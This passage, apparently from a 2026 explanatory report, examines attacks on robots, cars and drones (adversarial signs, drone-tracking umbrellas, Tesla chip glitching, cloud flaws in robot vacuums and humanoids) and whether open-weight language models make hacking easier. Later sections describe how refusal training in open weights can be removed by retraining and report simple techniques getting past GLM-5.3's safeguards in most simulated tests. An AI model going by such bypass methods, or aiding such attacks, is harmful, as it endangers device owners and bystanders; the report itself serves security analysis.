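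Three runs are too few to tell an attack that always works from one that usually does. The 84 failed runs are better evidence that these attacks rarely work on these cars. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems generous, because the figure counts every car sold by the five brands, and for four of those brands the researchers tested only one model.

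### What a car's memory does to an attack

The researchers' main suggested explanation is that many cars store a sign once they have detected it. To test this, they showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars behaved every time as if the sign were still there. Tracking software typically keeps an object for at most three seconds after losing sight of it, but these three cars kept the sign until they had passed its position, however long that took.

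This makes a sign hard to hide, because the car needs only one good look. Suppose the camera gets ten separate chances to detect a stop sign on the way towards it, and a sticker defeats the detector 90% of the time at each. To keep the sign off the display, the sticker has to win all ten:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

An attack that appears 90% effective when averaged over video frames would hide the sign from the driver on only about a third of approaches.

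For an attacker who wants the car to display a sign that doesn't exist, the same memory is a help. A fake that fools the detector only 10% of the time has ten chances to do so once, and the probability that it does is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The ten chances are not really independent, because the sticker, the light and the camera stay the same throughout. A sticker that works at 20 metres will probably work at 19. If the outcomes were perfectly linked, the sticker would hide the sign on 90% of approaches and the fake would appear on 10%. Real cases should fall somewhere between these figures and the ones above.

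Ten chances is also only an example. Wang, Xie and colleagues use two to five, because a sign is normally in view for at least two to five seconds and the cars could store it within one second. With five chances and a 50% success rate at each, hiding a sign works about 3% of the time and faking one works about 97% of the time.

Their measurements on open models show how average success rates can mislead. One attack, with full access to the model's weights, hid a stop sign in 99.9% of frames at 20 to 25 metres but in only 10% at 5 to 10 metres. Its average was 56.8%, yet a car with this kind of memory would almost always detect the sign at close range. After accounting for memory, the researchers estimated the attack's real success rate at 6.6%. When they applied the same correction to attacks transferred to six open models, the average for the three attacks fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, much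 closer to the result on the roof.

Storing signs in memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car that did not store signs resisted all six versions of the attacks on its stop-sign display, while the car that the attacks fooled did store them. Something else about these systems must matter, such as the model, the training data or the camera, and the manufacturers keep all of those private.

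The slow driving may also have made the cars seem better at detecting the sign than they would be on a real street. Each run began roughly 50 metres away, a distance that takes about 22 seconds to cover at 5 mph and less than 5 seconds at 25 mph. At normal street speeds a car would have far fewer chances to detect the sign, so a hiding attack that failed on the roof might work better there. However, motion blur could weaken the attack by distorting the printed pattern.

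### Faked signs and a patterned umbrella

If the account of memory is right, faking signs should work better than hiding them. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), which shares authors with the four-car study, supports this. The researchers used an image generator to design posters that a sign-reading model classifies as a particular sign but most people do not, such as a speed-limit sign with a robot in place of the number. About 21% of people shown the fake stop signs thought they were real.

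Researchers prepared the posters on YOLOv5 and tried them on two commercial cars from leading brands. One poster was a fake 5 km/h speed limit sign and the other a fake children-crossing sign. The cars drove past ten times in each arrangement, and the false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs. Between runs, the researchers moved the car away and cleared its memory so that a detection in one run could not carry over into the next.

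This is strong evidence that an attack prepared on an open model can work on a car whose model is closed, and it rules out any general claim that secret weights protect against such attacks. The evidence covers only two cars and two types of sign. It also doesn't settle how much the memory contributed, since the method itself was better at transferring. In outdoor tests, the fake stop signs fooled six other open detectors in 64% to 100% of frames without any help from memory.

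A wrong sign on the dashboard also does not necessarily cause an accident. An alert driver who sees a 5 km/h limit on a main road will ignore it. A car that adjusts its own speed to the signs it reads might brake hard with another vehicle behind it, but the researchers tested a car's response only in simulation. The simulated car stopped for the fake stop sign in all ten runs.

In tests on drones, the machine does act on what it detects. Many camera drones can follow a person by drawing a box around them in the camera image and flying so that the box stays the same size. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) exploited this by printing patterns on umbrellas. When the person opens the umbrella, the drone's software locks on to a small part of the pattern, the box shrinks, and the drone flies closer as though the person were moving away.

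Researchers prepared attack patterns on open tracking models and tested them on three drones that anyone can buy, flying each drone ten times. The two smallest follow their target from about two metres, and both crashed, the DJI Neo in 60% of flights and the HoverAir X1 in 80%. The larger DJI Mini 4 Pro never crashed. It started 12 metres away and came within 9 metres in 60% of flights, close enough for the researchers to catch it with a net gun. They suspect that it checks its tracking in ways the smaller drones don't.

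Only one of the patterns worked on the drones. The researchers had prepared it on a model called MixFormer, and it happens to look like a standing person. The others failed, which suggests that an umbrella alone was not enough to confuse the drones. But MixFormer's weights may have had little to do with the one success, since software built to follow people could be expected to respond to a picture of a person. The successful pattern had transferred only weakly between open models, averaging about 18% on the researchers' strict measure.

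The drone was following the person who carried the umbrella. Xie and colleagues point out that someone being stalked by a stranger's drone might welcome such an umbrella. An owner who uses a drone to film a bicycle ride faces little risk from the umbrella unless they carry it themselves.

### Closed products built on open models

Some closed products, like the delivery robot imagined earlier, contain a fine-tuned open model. Experiments on open models suggest that identifying the base model can greatly help an attacker. The patches prepared on OpenVLA severely impaired some models derived from it but barely affected π0.

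The maker's fine-tuning data seems to matter too. Lu and colleagues' LIBERO surrogate was trained on one group of tasks, the long ones. Patches prepared on it by four of the six older methods cut the success rate of the OpenVLA-oft version trained for those same tasks from 94% to 3% or 4%. When the patches were prepared by the same four methods on the surrogate trained on real recordings, the robot still completed 80% to 90% of the long tasks. So an attacker may need something like the maker's training data as well as the base model, at least with the older methods. The delivery company's fifteen hours of recordings could be worth keeping private, even though the base model is public.

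Fine-tuning doesn't always break an attack. *Beyond Crash* (2026) considers an attacker who has copied a car's driving model before an update changes the one in the car. Its researchers prepared an adversarial patch on one open driving model and tried it on a related model, which used the same type of network to process images but differed in the parts that choose the car's movements. They also tried it on a version of the second model that they had fine-tuned on further data. The patch did about as well as it would have if they had fully known the target model's weights. An old patch may therefore still work after an over-the-air update retrains a model.

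A family connection is no guarantee of transfer either, as Tae and Lee's poor results between π0 and π0.5 showed.

None of these studies tested an attack on a commercial machine known to run a fine-tuned version of a particular open model. The makers of the cars and drones do not disclose which models their products run, so outsiders cannot tell how closely related YOLOv5 or MixFormer was to the real model. A proper test would compare two patches on the finished machine, one prepared on the product's actual base model and the other on an unrelated model. The integrator has everything it needs to run this test before the robot goes on sale, and could repeat it after each update.

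## Does keeping a product closed protect its users?

Keeping a model secret makes some attacks harder. The stickers that failed on the car-park roof would probably have worked more often if the researchers had designed them using the cars' own models. But secrecy only helps against attackers who need access to the hidden model. Researchers reported serious flaws in several closed robots in 2026, and exploiting them did not require the model's weights.

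### What secrecy can do

Secrecy works best when the model stays on the maker's servers. In one of the simulated attacks described earlier, an attacker without the weights needed about 200,000 queries to make a patch. If a hosted service allowed each customer 1,000 queries a day, that attack would take about 200 days. The maker might also notice thousands of almost identical pictures coming from one account and close it. The attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, but that costs money and may attract attention too.

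These controls stop working once the maker sells the model inside a machine. The buyer can disconnect the machine from the network and show it pictures for a year without the maker knowing. The maker has to rely on locks, such as encryption and a start-up check that rejects altered software.

Protecting a model against extraction makes it expensive to extract the first time but does little to prevent later access. Suppose it takes $50,000 worth of equipment and expert time to read the model out of one car. That is too much to spend on a prank against a neighbour. But cars with the same software version generally carry the same model, so someone targeting a fleet of 500,000 cars would spend only ten cents per car. If that person then publishes the file, everyone else can get it for free.

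Cryptographers usually assume that an opponent will find out how a system works, so they rely on short keys that they can replace if one leaks. By this standard, the weights in a product are a poor secret, because every customer has a copy and replacing a leaked model means training another. Even retraining might not be enough, since the tests on related driving models suggested that an adversarial patch made using an old version can still work on the new one.

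### Inside Tesla's Autopilot computer

Tesla uses several security measures to protect the computer that runs Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. In December 2023, Christian Werling, Niclas Kühnapfel, Hans Niklas Jacob and Oleg Drokin, most of them from TU Berlin, explained at the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg how they had bypassed these measures. They worked on a computer from a recent car, according to Keysight (2024), an electronics-testing company. They briefly disturbed a chip's power supply to get past the check that should have rejected their software.

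In their abstract for the CCC, the hacker club that runs the congress, the researchers say they could extract any code and user data from the computer. They say they also extracted cryptographic keys, including one unique to that computer, which it uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers. They do not list the driving model's weights among what they extracted, although they mention the models among the things Tesla's security protects.

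A later talk, *Glitching AP4* by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, examined the newer Autopilot computer, which Tesla introduced in 2023. The car downloads the model's weights in encrypted form, and by design the readable version never leaves protected memory in the chip that runs the model. But the researchers list the key to the weights among the things an attacker can extract. Someone with that key and the encrypted file should be able to read the model. Two other keys, which belong to the chip itself, seemed safe.

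The researchers had to remove more components from the circuit board, but they found no new defence against their attack. On the one chip they measured, the attack worked 292 times in 60,083 tries, or about once every six seconds at 33 tries a second. Tesla had already released this computer by the time of the first talk, so the lack of a new defence doesn't mean that the company ignored the findings. Makers usually can't fix this kind of weakness with an over-the-air update, because the first instructions a chip runs are permanent.

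The attack endangers Tesla drivers indirectly, through what an attacker could learn from it. It requires the car's computer, a workbench and some soldering skill, and a person with that much time alone with a car could sabotage it more simply. Kühnapfel and colleagues list adversarial attacks among the things outsiders could study with this access. Anyone who read the weights would have white-box access to a model that other attackers can study only through surrogate models.

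The researchers also want outsiders to have this access so that they can look for privacy violations and investigate crashes. They point out in their CCC abstract that the locks protecting Tesla's models from competitors also keep third parties away from camera recordings that could help explain an accident. They broke in partly because of rumours about hidden Autopilot features, and they now think the opportunity for this sort of independent analysis is disappearing. If they are right, better locks will keep out independent investigators as well as attackers designing stickers.

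Some of the people trying to break into a car's computers will be its owners. In 2023, a group of hackers broke into Tesla's entertainment computer, which let them alter its software and, for a time, switch on features that Tesla charges for. An owner who only wants free heated seats may still publish a method that someone else could use to cause harm.

### Getting into other people's robots

Breaking into home robots has taken much less effort. Early in 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. Using an AI coding assistant, he worked out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and extracted the digital token that proved it was his. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in Fortune that the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

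Azdoufal could watch live video from inside people's homes, listen through the microphones and obtain floor plans. He had asked for data with his own token and received other people's as well. Keller stresses in an article for the Swiss retailer Digitec that Azdoufal hadn't broken into DJI's servers. Counts of the exposed machines vary. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* includes a social media post that gives a figure of more than 10,000.

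In July a researcher known as tokay0 published a very similar flaw in Shark vacuums. Each vacuum carries a digital certificate that identifies it to the maker's cloud service, which runs on Amazon's servers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, a certificate from one vacuum could be enough to control others in the same Amazon region. An attacker could read the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password and, on models with a camera, see through it.

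In 24 hours, tokay0 counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers in one region, and 673,816 of those machines replied to a test message in a way that suggested they would accept commands. He took control only of vacuums he had bought. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) found no public evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

Both makers confused checking that a device is genuine with checking what it is allowed to do. In *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026), the security tester Edwin Shuttleworth describes the Shark flaw as a failure to separate authentication from authorisation. The server checked that a message came from a genuine Shark vacuum, but not whether that vacuum was allowed to control another. A hotel would have the same problem if every guest's key opened every room. Stronger protection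 on the vacuums would have made the first certificate harder to extract, but an attacker needs only one and can buy the vacuum that contains it.

A walking robot can do more harm than a vacuum. In August the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two ways to take over the G1 EDU, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. One began within Bluetooth range and needed no pairing. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), it worked because Unitree's cloud service would give a logged-in customer the secret key to somebody else's robot without checking who owned it, the same mistake that DJI and Shark had made.

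Laflamme used that key and another flaw to gain full control of the computer that runs the robot's movement. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that this also gave him access to the cameras and speakers, and that one hacked robot could pass the attack to the next one in range. Laflamme tested this only with two robots in one room, so it is unknown how far the attack would spread among robots in ordinary use.

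An attacker who controls a robot's computer can do things that an attacker with a printed patch can't. Limits on speed and force can restrain a robot whose model has misread a picture, but if those limits run on the same computer, the attacker may be able to switch them off. IOActive (2026), a security company whose researchers found nearly 50 flaws in robots from several makers in 2017, says that a flaw in a robot can hurt the person next to it, whereas a flaw in a website leaks data.

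Bystanders are also the main people at risk from the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces and security teams. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, describes three flaws. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch through its cameras, steer it and operate its emergency stop without logging in. Someone with an altered version of the app could join a session unnoticed. An attacker on the local network could disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control.

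Sometimes the weak point of a closed product is the secret it relies on. The US cybersecurity agency CISA warns in *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* that several Ecovacs cleaning robots had a cryptographic key written into their software and did not properly check the code they downloaded, so an attacker could have sent them malicious updates. A key of this kind is usually the same in every unit, so anyone who extracts it from one machine has the key to all the others.

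These flaws were in the apps, wireless connections and cloud services around the model, so a vacuum with an open-weight model, or with no learned model, could have had any of them.

### How the makers responded

DJI replied to the report within 24 hours, and Keller dates the final fix to 11 February. The company said it had found the problem itself in late January. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reports that a DJI spokesperson told The Verge the flaw was fixed, but that Azdoufal showed shortly afterwards that thousands of vacuums were still exposed, including the journalist's own. DJI had not applied its first patch to all of its servers.

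Azdoufal also said he found at least two more flaws. One let him watch his own vacuum's camera without entering the PIN, and DJI had still not fixed it in mid-February. DJI later paid him a $30,000 bounty, according to Tom's Hardware.

Owners of Shark products waited longer for a fix. By tokay0's account, he reported the flaw on 1 March, and the maker, SharkNinja, acknowledged it on 12 March. In late April the company said it was reviewing the report, and on 3 July it promised to finish by 10 July. That date passed without a fix, and tokay0 published the details. SharkNinja then said that it had "completely addressed" the problem. Rogerson dates the fix to 20 July, about 20 weeks after the first report. The company may have been about to fix the flaw even if tokay0 had not published, but for most of that time its customers had no reason to suspect a problem.

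Unitree seems to have become better at handling reports of security flaws. In 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported an earlier flaw that could let an attacker take over whole fleets of its robots. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the company stopped answering them after two months, and they then decided to go public. Unitree fixed its cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published his findings. It also paid him $6,700 in bounties, and he praised its security team.

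It is less certain whether the robot's own software has been fixed. On 28 August The Hacker News could not confirm that any version fixed the flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. has since reported that Unitree released new firmware on 1 September that is said to block the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it. For the Vision 60, INCIBE's July advisory listed no solution, and there was still no sign of one in early December.

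DJI, SharkNinja and Unitree could all repair their servers without asking owners to install anything, which is convenient, especially for owners who never install updates. It also meant that until the company acted, an owner who heard about the flaw could do little except disconnect the machine.

### Counting the flaws

On 2 December, the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software they use. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the database's first results, based on data up to 16 November. The security firm VicOne helped build the database, and security firms benefit when robots look insecure, but the records are of publicly disclosed flaws.

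Of 255 records about robots, 167 (65.5%) described flaws that someone could exploit over a network without logging in or needing the user to do anything. The group judged that the flaws in 81 of the 255 could seriously affect physical safety. Of all 1,134 records the group assessed, only 8 described flaws that required someone to touch the hardware, so the attack on Tesla's computer is unusual in this respect. Keeping a robot behind a locked door doesn't stop most of these attackers from reaching it.

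The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the robot records (49.8%), compared with 90% of those for AI software. These figures compare robots with software, and either can be open or closed, so they don't show whether closed products are fixed less often than open ones. Open robot software has flaws of the same sort. Vulners, a database of software flaws, lists one from April in Hugging Face's LeRobot, which accepted data over a network without checking who had sent it.

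A database can also miss repairs that were never announced. Suppose developers repaired 90 of 100 flaws in open products and 90 of 100 in closed ones. The open projects make their repairs in public, where anyone can confirm all 90, but the closed makers repair their servers quietly and announce only half of their repairs. The database would then show 90% of flaws repaired in the open products and 45% in the closed ones, although their owners were equally well protected. The real gap could have other causes, including makers who don't repair their robots, but we can't identify the cause from the percentages.

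The counts also depend on which products researchers examine. A researcher can buy a cheap vacuum and take it apart at home, but can't do that with a robotaxi. A product with few records may be safe, or researchers may not have examined it. The records also don't include how many people own each machine. One flaw in a popular vacuum can expose people in hundreds of thousands of homes, far more than ten flaws would in a laboratory robot used by a few graduate students.

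Comparing open with closed products would require giving the same testers equal time with similar robots of each kind, then recording what they found and how long the owners waited for repairs. The database supports only the narrower conclusion that researchers have found many robot flaws that keeping weights secret does nothing to prevent, and that nobody has confirmed a repair for half of them.

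### What the maker can see and do

The DJI flaw was so serious because DJI had already built a way to reach the cameras, microphones and maps through its servers. Azdoufal didn't have to add anything to the vacuums. SharkNinja's cloud service went further and, according to Tom's Hardware, could send short commands that a vacuum would run with full control of its own system. A maker might want this for remote repairs, and owners may like being able to check on the dog from work. But a dishonest employee could use the same channels, and so could a government with the power to compel the company.

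These channels are well documented because researchers used them. Their existence does not show that anyone at DJI or SharkNinja watched a customer's home, but an owner cannot check this independently, since any record of who looked would be on the company's servers.

In *Robot vacuums have a major privacy problem you should be aware of*, Godwin (2026) advises owners to learn how their vacuum shares what it records. A home router can show them where a robot sends data, when and how much, but not what the data contains if the robot encrypts it.

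The amount of data a robot sends can still rule some things out. Video at one megabit per second comes to 450 megabytes an hour, so a robot that sends 5 megabytes a day isn't streaming its camera all day. But those 5 megabytes could hold about 40 seconds of video, or a floor plan and a few dozen photographs.

The published evidence cannot settle several accusations against Unitree. Posch (2026), in *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs*, describes an investigation by Benn Jordan, who found what Posch calls highly suspicious traffic from a robot dog to Chinese servers when its software detected no one watching. A Chinese company's product could have ordinary reasons to contact servers in China, such as reporting a fault or checking for updates. The timing is harder to explain innocently, if Jordan is right about it, but showing that the robot was spying would require knowing what it sent.

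*Insecure Humanoids*, from the security firm Alias Robotics, reports that Unitree's humanoids send data out and warns that such machines can become platforms for espionage. Other researchers can check the data flow by monitoring the robot's connections, but that won't show whether whoever receives the data uses it for espionage.

There is firmer evidence of a hidden way into an older Unitree robot dog, the Go1. Makris, who also worked on the 2025 fleet flaw, found what IEEE Spectrum calls a backdoor in it. An American national security assessment that supported the July 2026 ban on new foreign-made robots cited an April 2025 report of a backdoor in foreign-made robot dogs that gave remote access to the camera and full control. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), which summarises the assessment, describes the backdoor as only "potentially"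 pre-installed.

Makris has wondered whether Unitree introduces such flaws on purpose or through sloppy development, and told IEEE Spectrum that "both answers are equally bad." That is nearly true for a family with the robot at home, because a stranger can use either kind of flaw. But the cause affects what the family should do next. A careless maker may fix the flaw when someone reports it, as Unitree did in 2026, whereas a maker that wanted the access could close one route and open another with the next update.

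Open code makes these questions easier to answer. For example, someone who doubts comma's documentation about openpilot's uploads of driving data can read the code that uploads it. Open weights alone would not help, because the weights determine how the machine moves, while other software controls what data it sends to the company.

Some makers of closed products now compete on privacy. *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy* (Campbell, 2026) describes the Romo 2 range, launched in September, as placing a new emphasis on protecting data. A buyer can't easily check a promise about what happens on DJI's servers. A vacuum that is supposed to work entirely offline is easier to check, because the owner can leave it off the Wi-Fi and see whether it still cleans the floor. If they later connect it for an update, though, it could send whatever it has stored. Tom's Hardware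 says offline vacuums have attracted more interest since the recent flaws.

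## Do open-weight models make attacks on other people's products easier?

The flaws in the DJI and Shark vacuums were ordinary programming mistakes. Finding such mistakes requires reading through an app's code, working out how the machine communicates with its maker, and testing many guesses. Language models can now do much of this work. Avoiding products that contain open models doesn't protect an owner from attackers who use language models this way.

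An attacker can also use a closed language model for the same job. How much an open model helps depends on how hard closed models are to misuse and what other tools the attacker has.

### What the developer controls after a download

A company that hosts a closed model receives every request, so it can refuse some, keep a record of the rest, and close accounts that look suspicious. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them had tried to use Claude for hacking, surveillance, fraud and other harmful purposes. The report shows that criminals do try closed models and that the controls catch some of them, but it can cover only the attempts Anthropic noticed.

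Honest and dishonest requests can look identical. Sammy Azdoufal asked a coding assistant harmless questions about his own vacuum, but a burglar could ask the same ones. If a provider refuses such requests, it will frustrate many hobbyists. Allowing them will help some burglars, but the provider will at least have a record of who asked, which may help the police later.

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can no longer screen their requests or close their accounts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that this makes increasingly capable open models harder to control, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Hacking a stranger's robot is still a crime, but the only technical barrier left is whatever safeguards the developer trained into the weights.

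Those safeguards are weak because they are part of the model's weights, and anyone who holds the weights can change them. Developers usually teach a language model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples of refusals. Further training can stop the refusals while leaving the model's knowledge of software largely intact, since the model learned how programs work and fail before it learned to refuse. Developers can't easily remove that knowledge, because a model needs it to repair faulty code.

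Researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests, according to the news site Newsroom America (2026). Attackers don't need to do the retraining themselves, because one person can do it and publish the result. The French site Le Fil IA (2026), in an AI-written summary of an article in The Decoder, reports that this has already happened to GLM-5.3, an open-weight language model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August.

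### The cost of running a large model

The robot models described earlier run on a single gaming card, but the best open language models are far too big for one. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, according to Sivesind (2026) in *Alert*, and its successor, GLM-5.3, uses the same base model, according to Z.ai's page *GLM-5.3*. At one byte per weight, the weights alone take up 744 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in eight H100 processors, the $200,000 set-up that Llama 3.1 405B needed. Storing each weight in half a byte would bring the model down to 372 gigabytes, probably with some loss of quality. Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, has 2.8 trillion weights according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*, so it would need 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte each.

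Few burglars own a machine like that, but they can rent one. If each processor cost $3 an hour, renting eight for ten hours would cost $240. Paying a company that hosts the open model costs even less. Le Fil IA reports that a lighter version of GLM-5.3 built a reliable attack on Google's Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. But an attacker gives up some privacy by using a host, because the host can screen and record requests, as the provider of a closed model can.

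### A burglar and a robot vacuum

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. It is the difference between two amounts:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose a burglar wants to look through the camera of a family's robot vacuum to find out when the family is away. Without the new open model, the burglar could still use public hacking tools, published descriptions of flaws, or an older open model. A closed model could also help if the burglar pretended to be testing their own vacuum.

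The invented figures below show how many of 1,000 such burglars might get into the vacuum. Each row includes the tools in the rows above it.

| Tools available | Badly protected vacuum | Better protected vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools and published flaws | 100 | 0 |
| An older open model | 300 | 5 |
| A closed model, used deceptively | 320 | 20 |
| The new open model | 340 | 60 |

The new model is responsible for only 20 break-ins to the badly protected vacuum. Comparing it only with public tools would put the figure at 240, but 220 of those burglars would have got in with the older model or the closed one. The better protected vacuum suffers fewer break-ins, but the new model is responsible for 40 of the 60. A very capable open model may therefore add little risk for owners of the worst protected products and more for owners of better protected ones.

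The result also depends on how well other companies control their models. If closed providers stopped every deceptive burglar, the new model's contribution would rise to 40 for the first vacuum and 55 for the second, even though the model hadn't changed.

Comparing each release only with the one before can hide a large total increase in risk. If ten successive open models each helped 20 more burglars break in, every developer could truthfully say that its model made little difference, but together the models would have helped 200 more burglars.

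Hacking the vacuum is also only part of a burglary. A flaw in a maker's cloud service might expose vacuums in 24 countries, but a burglar has no use for a camera in another country. They have to match a vacuum to a nearby address and then get into the home. Many would find it easier to ring the doorbell to check whether anyone is home. The vacuum's camera is much more useful to a stalker who already knows where the victim lives and wants to watch them.

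### A lawnmower, an exoskeleton and a window cleaner

The most direct evidence on consumer robots comes from *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, March 2026). The researchers used an AI agent called CAI to look for flaws in the Hookii Neomow robot lawnmower, the HOBOT S7 Pro window-cleaning robot and the Hypershell X, a powered exoskeleton that helps people walk. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI and sells protection for robots. Olivier Laflamme, who later disclosed the flaws in Unitree's humanoid, also took part.

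The agent started with only the name of each product. It looked for ways to connect to the machine, searched for weaknesses and, where possible, tried them out. People guided it throughout and stepped in when a test reached the makers' own servers.

The study lists 38 flaws, and the researchers rated 30 of them high or critical in severity. Nine were in the lawnmower, and some of them gave access to the maker's whole fleet. The researchers counted 267 connected lawnmowers and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them. The lawnmower they tested reported its location every 30 seconds without encryption, which would let a burglar match a machine to an address.

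The exoskeleton had 12 flaws. It accepted a connection from any device within Bluetooth range, and some of its commands control the motors. The researchers thought one programming error might reverse a motor setting, but they found it by reading the code and did not confirm it on the machine. The window cleaner had 17 flaws and accepted movement commands from strangers. The researchers say that someone within about 70 metres could switch off its suction while it was attached to a window, which would endanger anyone on the pavement below.

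The agent took about seven hours in total to find these flaws, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues estimate that experts would have needed 33. This suggests a smaller change than they claim when they say that the work would previously have taken months of specialised research. For the exoskeleton, they had an actual comparison, because a separate team had examined it without the agent and reached similar results in about five hours. They describe their timings as approximate, not as controlled measurements.

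If people with no experience of robots could get the same results, there would be far more possible attackers, and that may matter more than the speed-up. The study doesn't test whether they could, because experienced security researchers guided the agent.

The study also doesn't show that open-weight models are to blame. The researchers call CAI open source, but that describes the software that plans the tasks and operates the tools. CAI also needs a language model to do the reasoning, and the study doesn't name the model used. If the model was closed, its provider's safeguards didn't prevent the work, and the flaws were found without an open-weight model. If it was open, an open model was good enough, but a closed one might have done just as well.

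To measure what open models add, researchers could run the same agent on the same robots several times and change only the language model. They would need an old open model, a new open model and a closed model with its normal safeguards, ideally with a group of beginners guiding each model. Because the flaws are simple, even the old model might succeed. A robot that takes orders from any phone nearby doesn't require the latest model to break into, so it resembles the badly protected vacuum in the table.

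### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained it in controlled environments to find software flaws. In Z.ai's own tests, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both closed models did better on a test of turning flaws into working attacks. Z.ai says on its page that the model's hacking ability developed faster than the company expected.

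Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks to run security checks and strengthen the safeguards. The journalists Baptista and Chen quote an observer who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. Z.ai also said that only verified users would get the most sensitive functions, but it cannot verify people who run a downloaded copy.

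On 29 September Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete attacks on software without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. They concluded that the release of GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though they accept that defenders can use the model too.

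The 64% to 100% range measures how often the safeguards failed, not how often an attack would succeed against a real target. Part of the difference from Claude may come from filters that a company can run around a hosted model but can't attach to a downloaded one. If so, Z.ai could not have matched Claude's result just by training the model more carefully.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to warn people about open models, because it sells access to closed ones. Fortune (2026) argued in August that open models threaten the leading laboratories' business of charging a large premium for the most capable AI, and that Anthropic had recently shifted its complaints from stolen intellectual property to safety. Some of its opponents also have commercial interests. In July, Jensen Huang published a statement in favour of open AI with the support of 77 organisations. His company, Nvidia, sells the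 processors that people use to run downloaded models. Anthropic did not sign the statement, and Fierce Network quotes Amodei's reply that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

Other testers support much of what Anthropic found. In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues cite, came out twelve days before Anthropic's. It rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking.

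In October, the security research firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 a more demanding test of 13 simulated attacks, each with several stages. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once and never completed the other ten. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. However, completing an attack once doesn't show that the model can do it reliably. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored its instructions, which would be a problem for criminals as well as honest users.

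The marginal risk of GLM-5.3 depends as much on how it compares with older open models as on how it compares with Claude. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on tests of building attacks, which suggests that the release helps attackers who cannot get past a closed provider's controls. The effect on robots is less certain. Security experts have worked on browsers like Chrome for years, but the window-cleaning robot would obey a stranger's phone, so attacking it may not require a stronger model.

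### How far open models trail closed ones

In late 2026, the best open models were a few months behind the best closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind on hacking tasks when the model came out in June. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI similarly estimated that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was comparable to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and that its overall ability was comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

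Open models have improved since then. In a later assessment, CAISI found that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 at developing attacks. According to Le Fil IA, Anthropic judged GLM-5.3 nearly as good at this as Claude Mythos Preview. That puts GLM-5.3 about four or five months behind Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April and gave only to selected defenders. Closed models also kept improving, and in October they still held the top eight places on one widely used ranking of language models.

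A few months is not much time for a robot maker to fix a flaw. SharkNinja took about 20 weeks to fix the one that tokay0 reported, roughly as long as the gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. If someone had used a closed model to find that flaw on the day the model was released, criminals might have had an open model of similar ability before customers were safe. Makers that fix flaws faster would benefit from the gap between closed and open models, but only if someone uses the closed model to check their products.

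### Has anyone been hurt?

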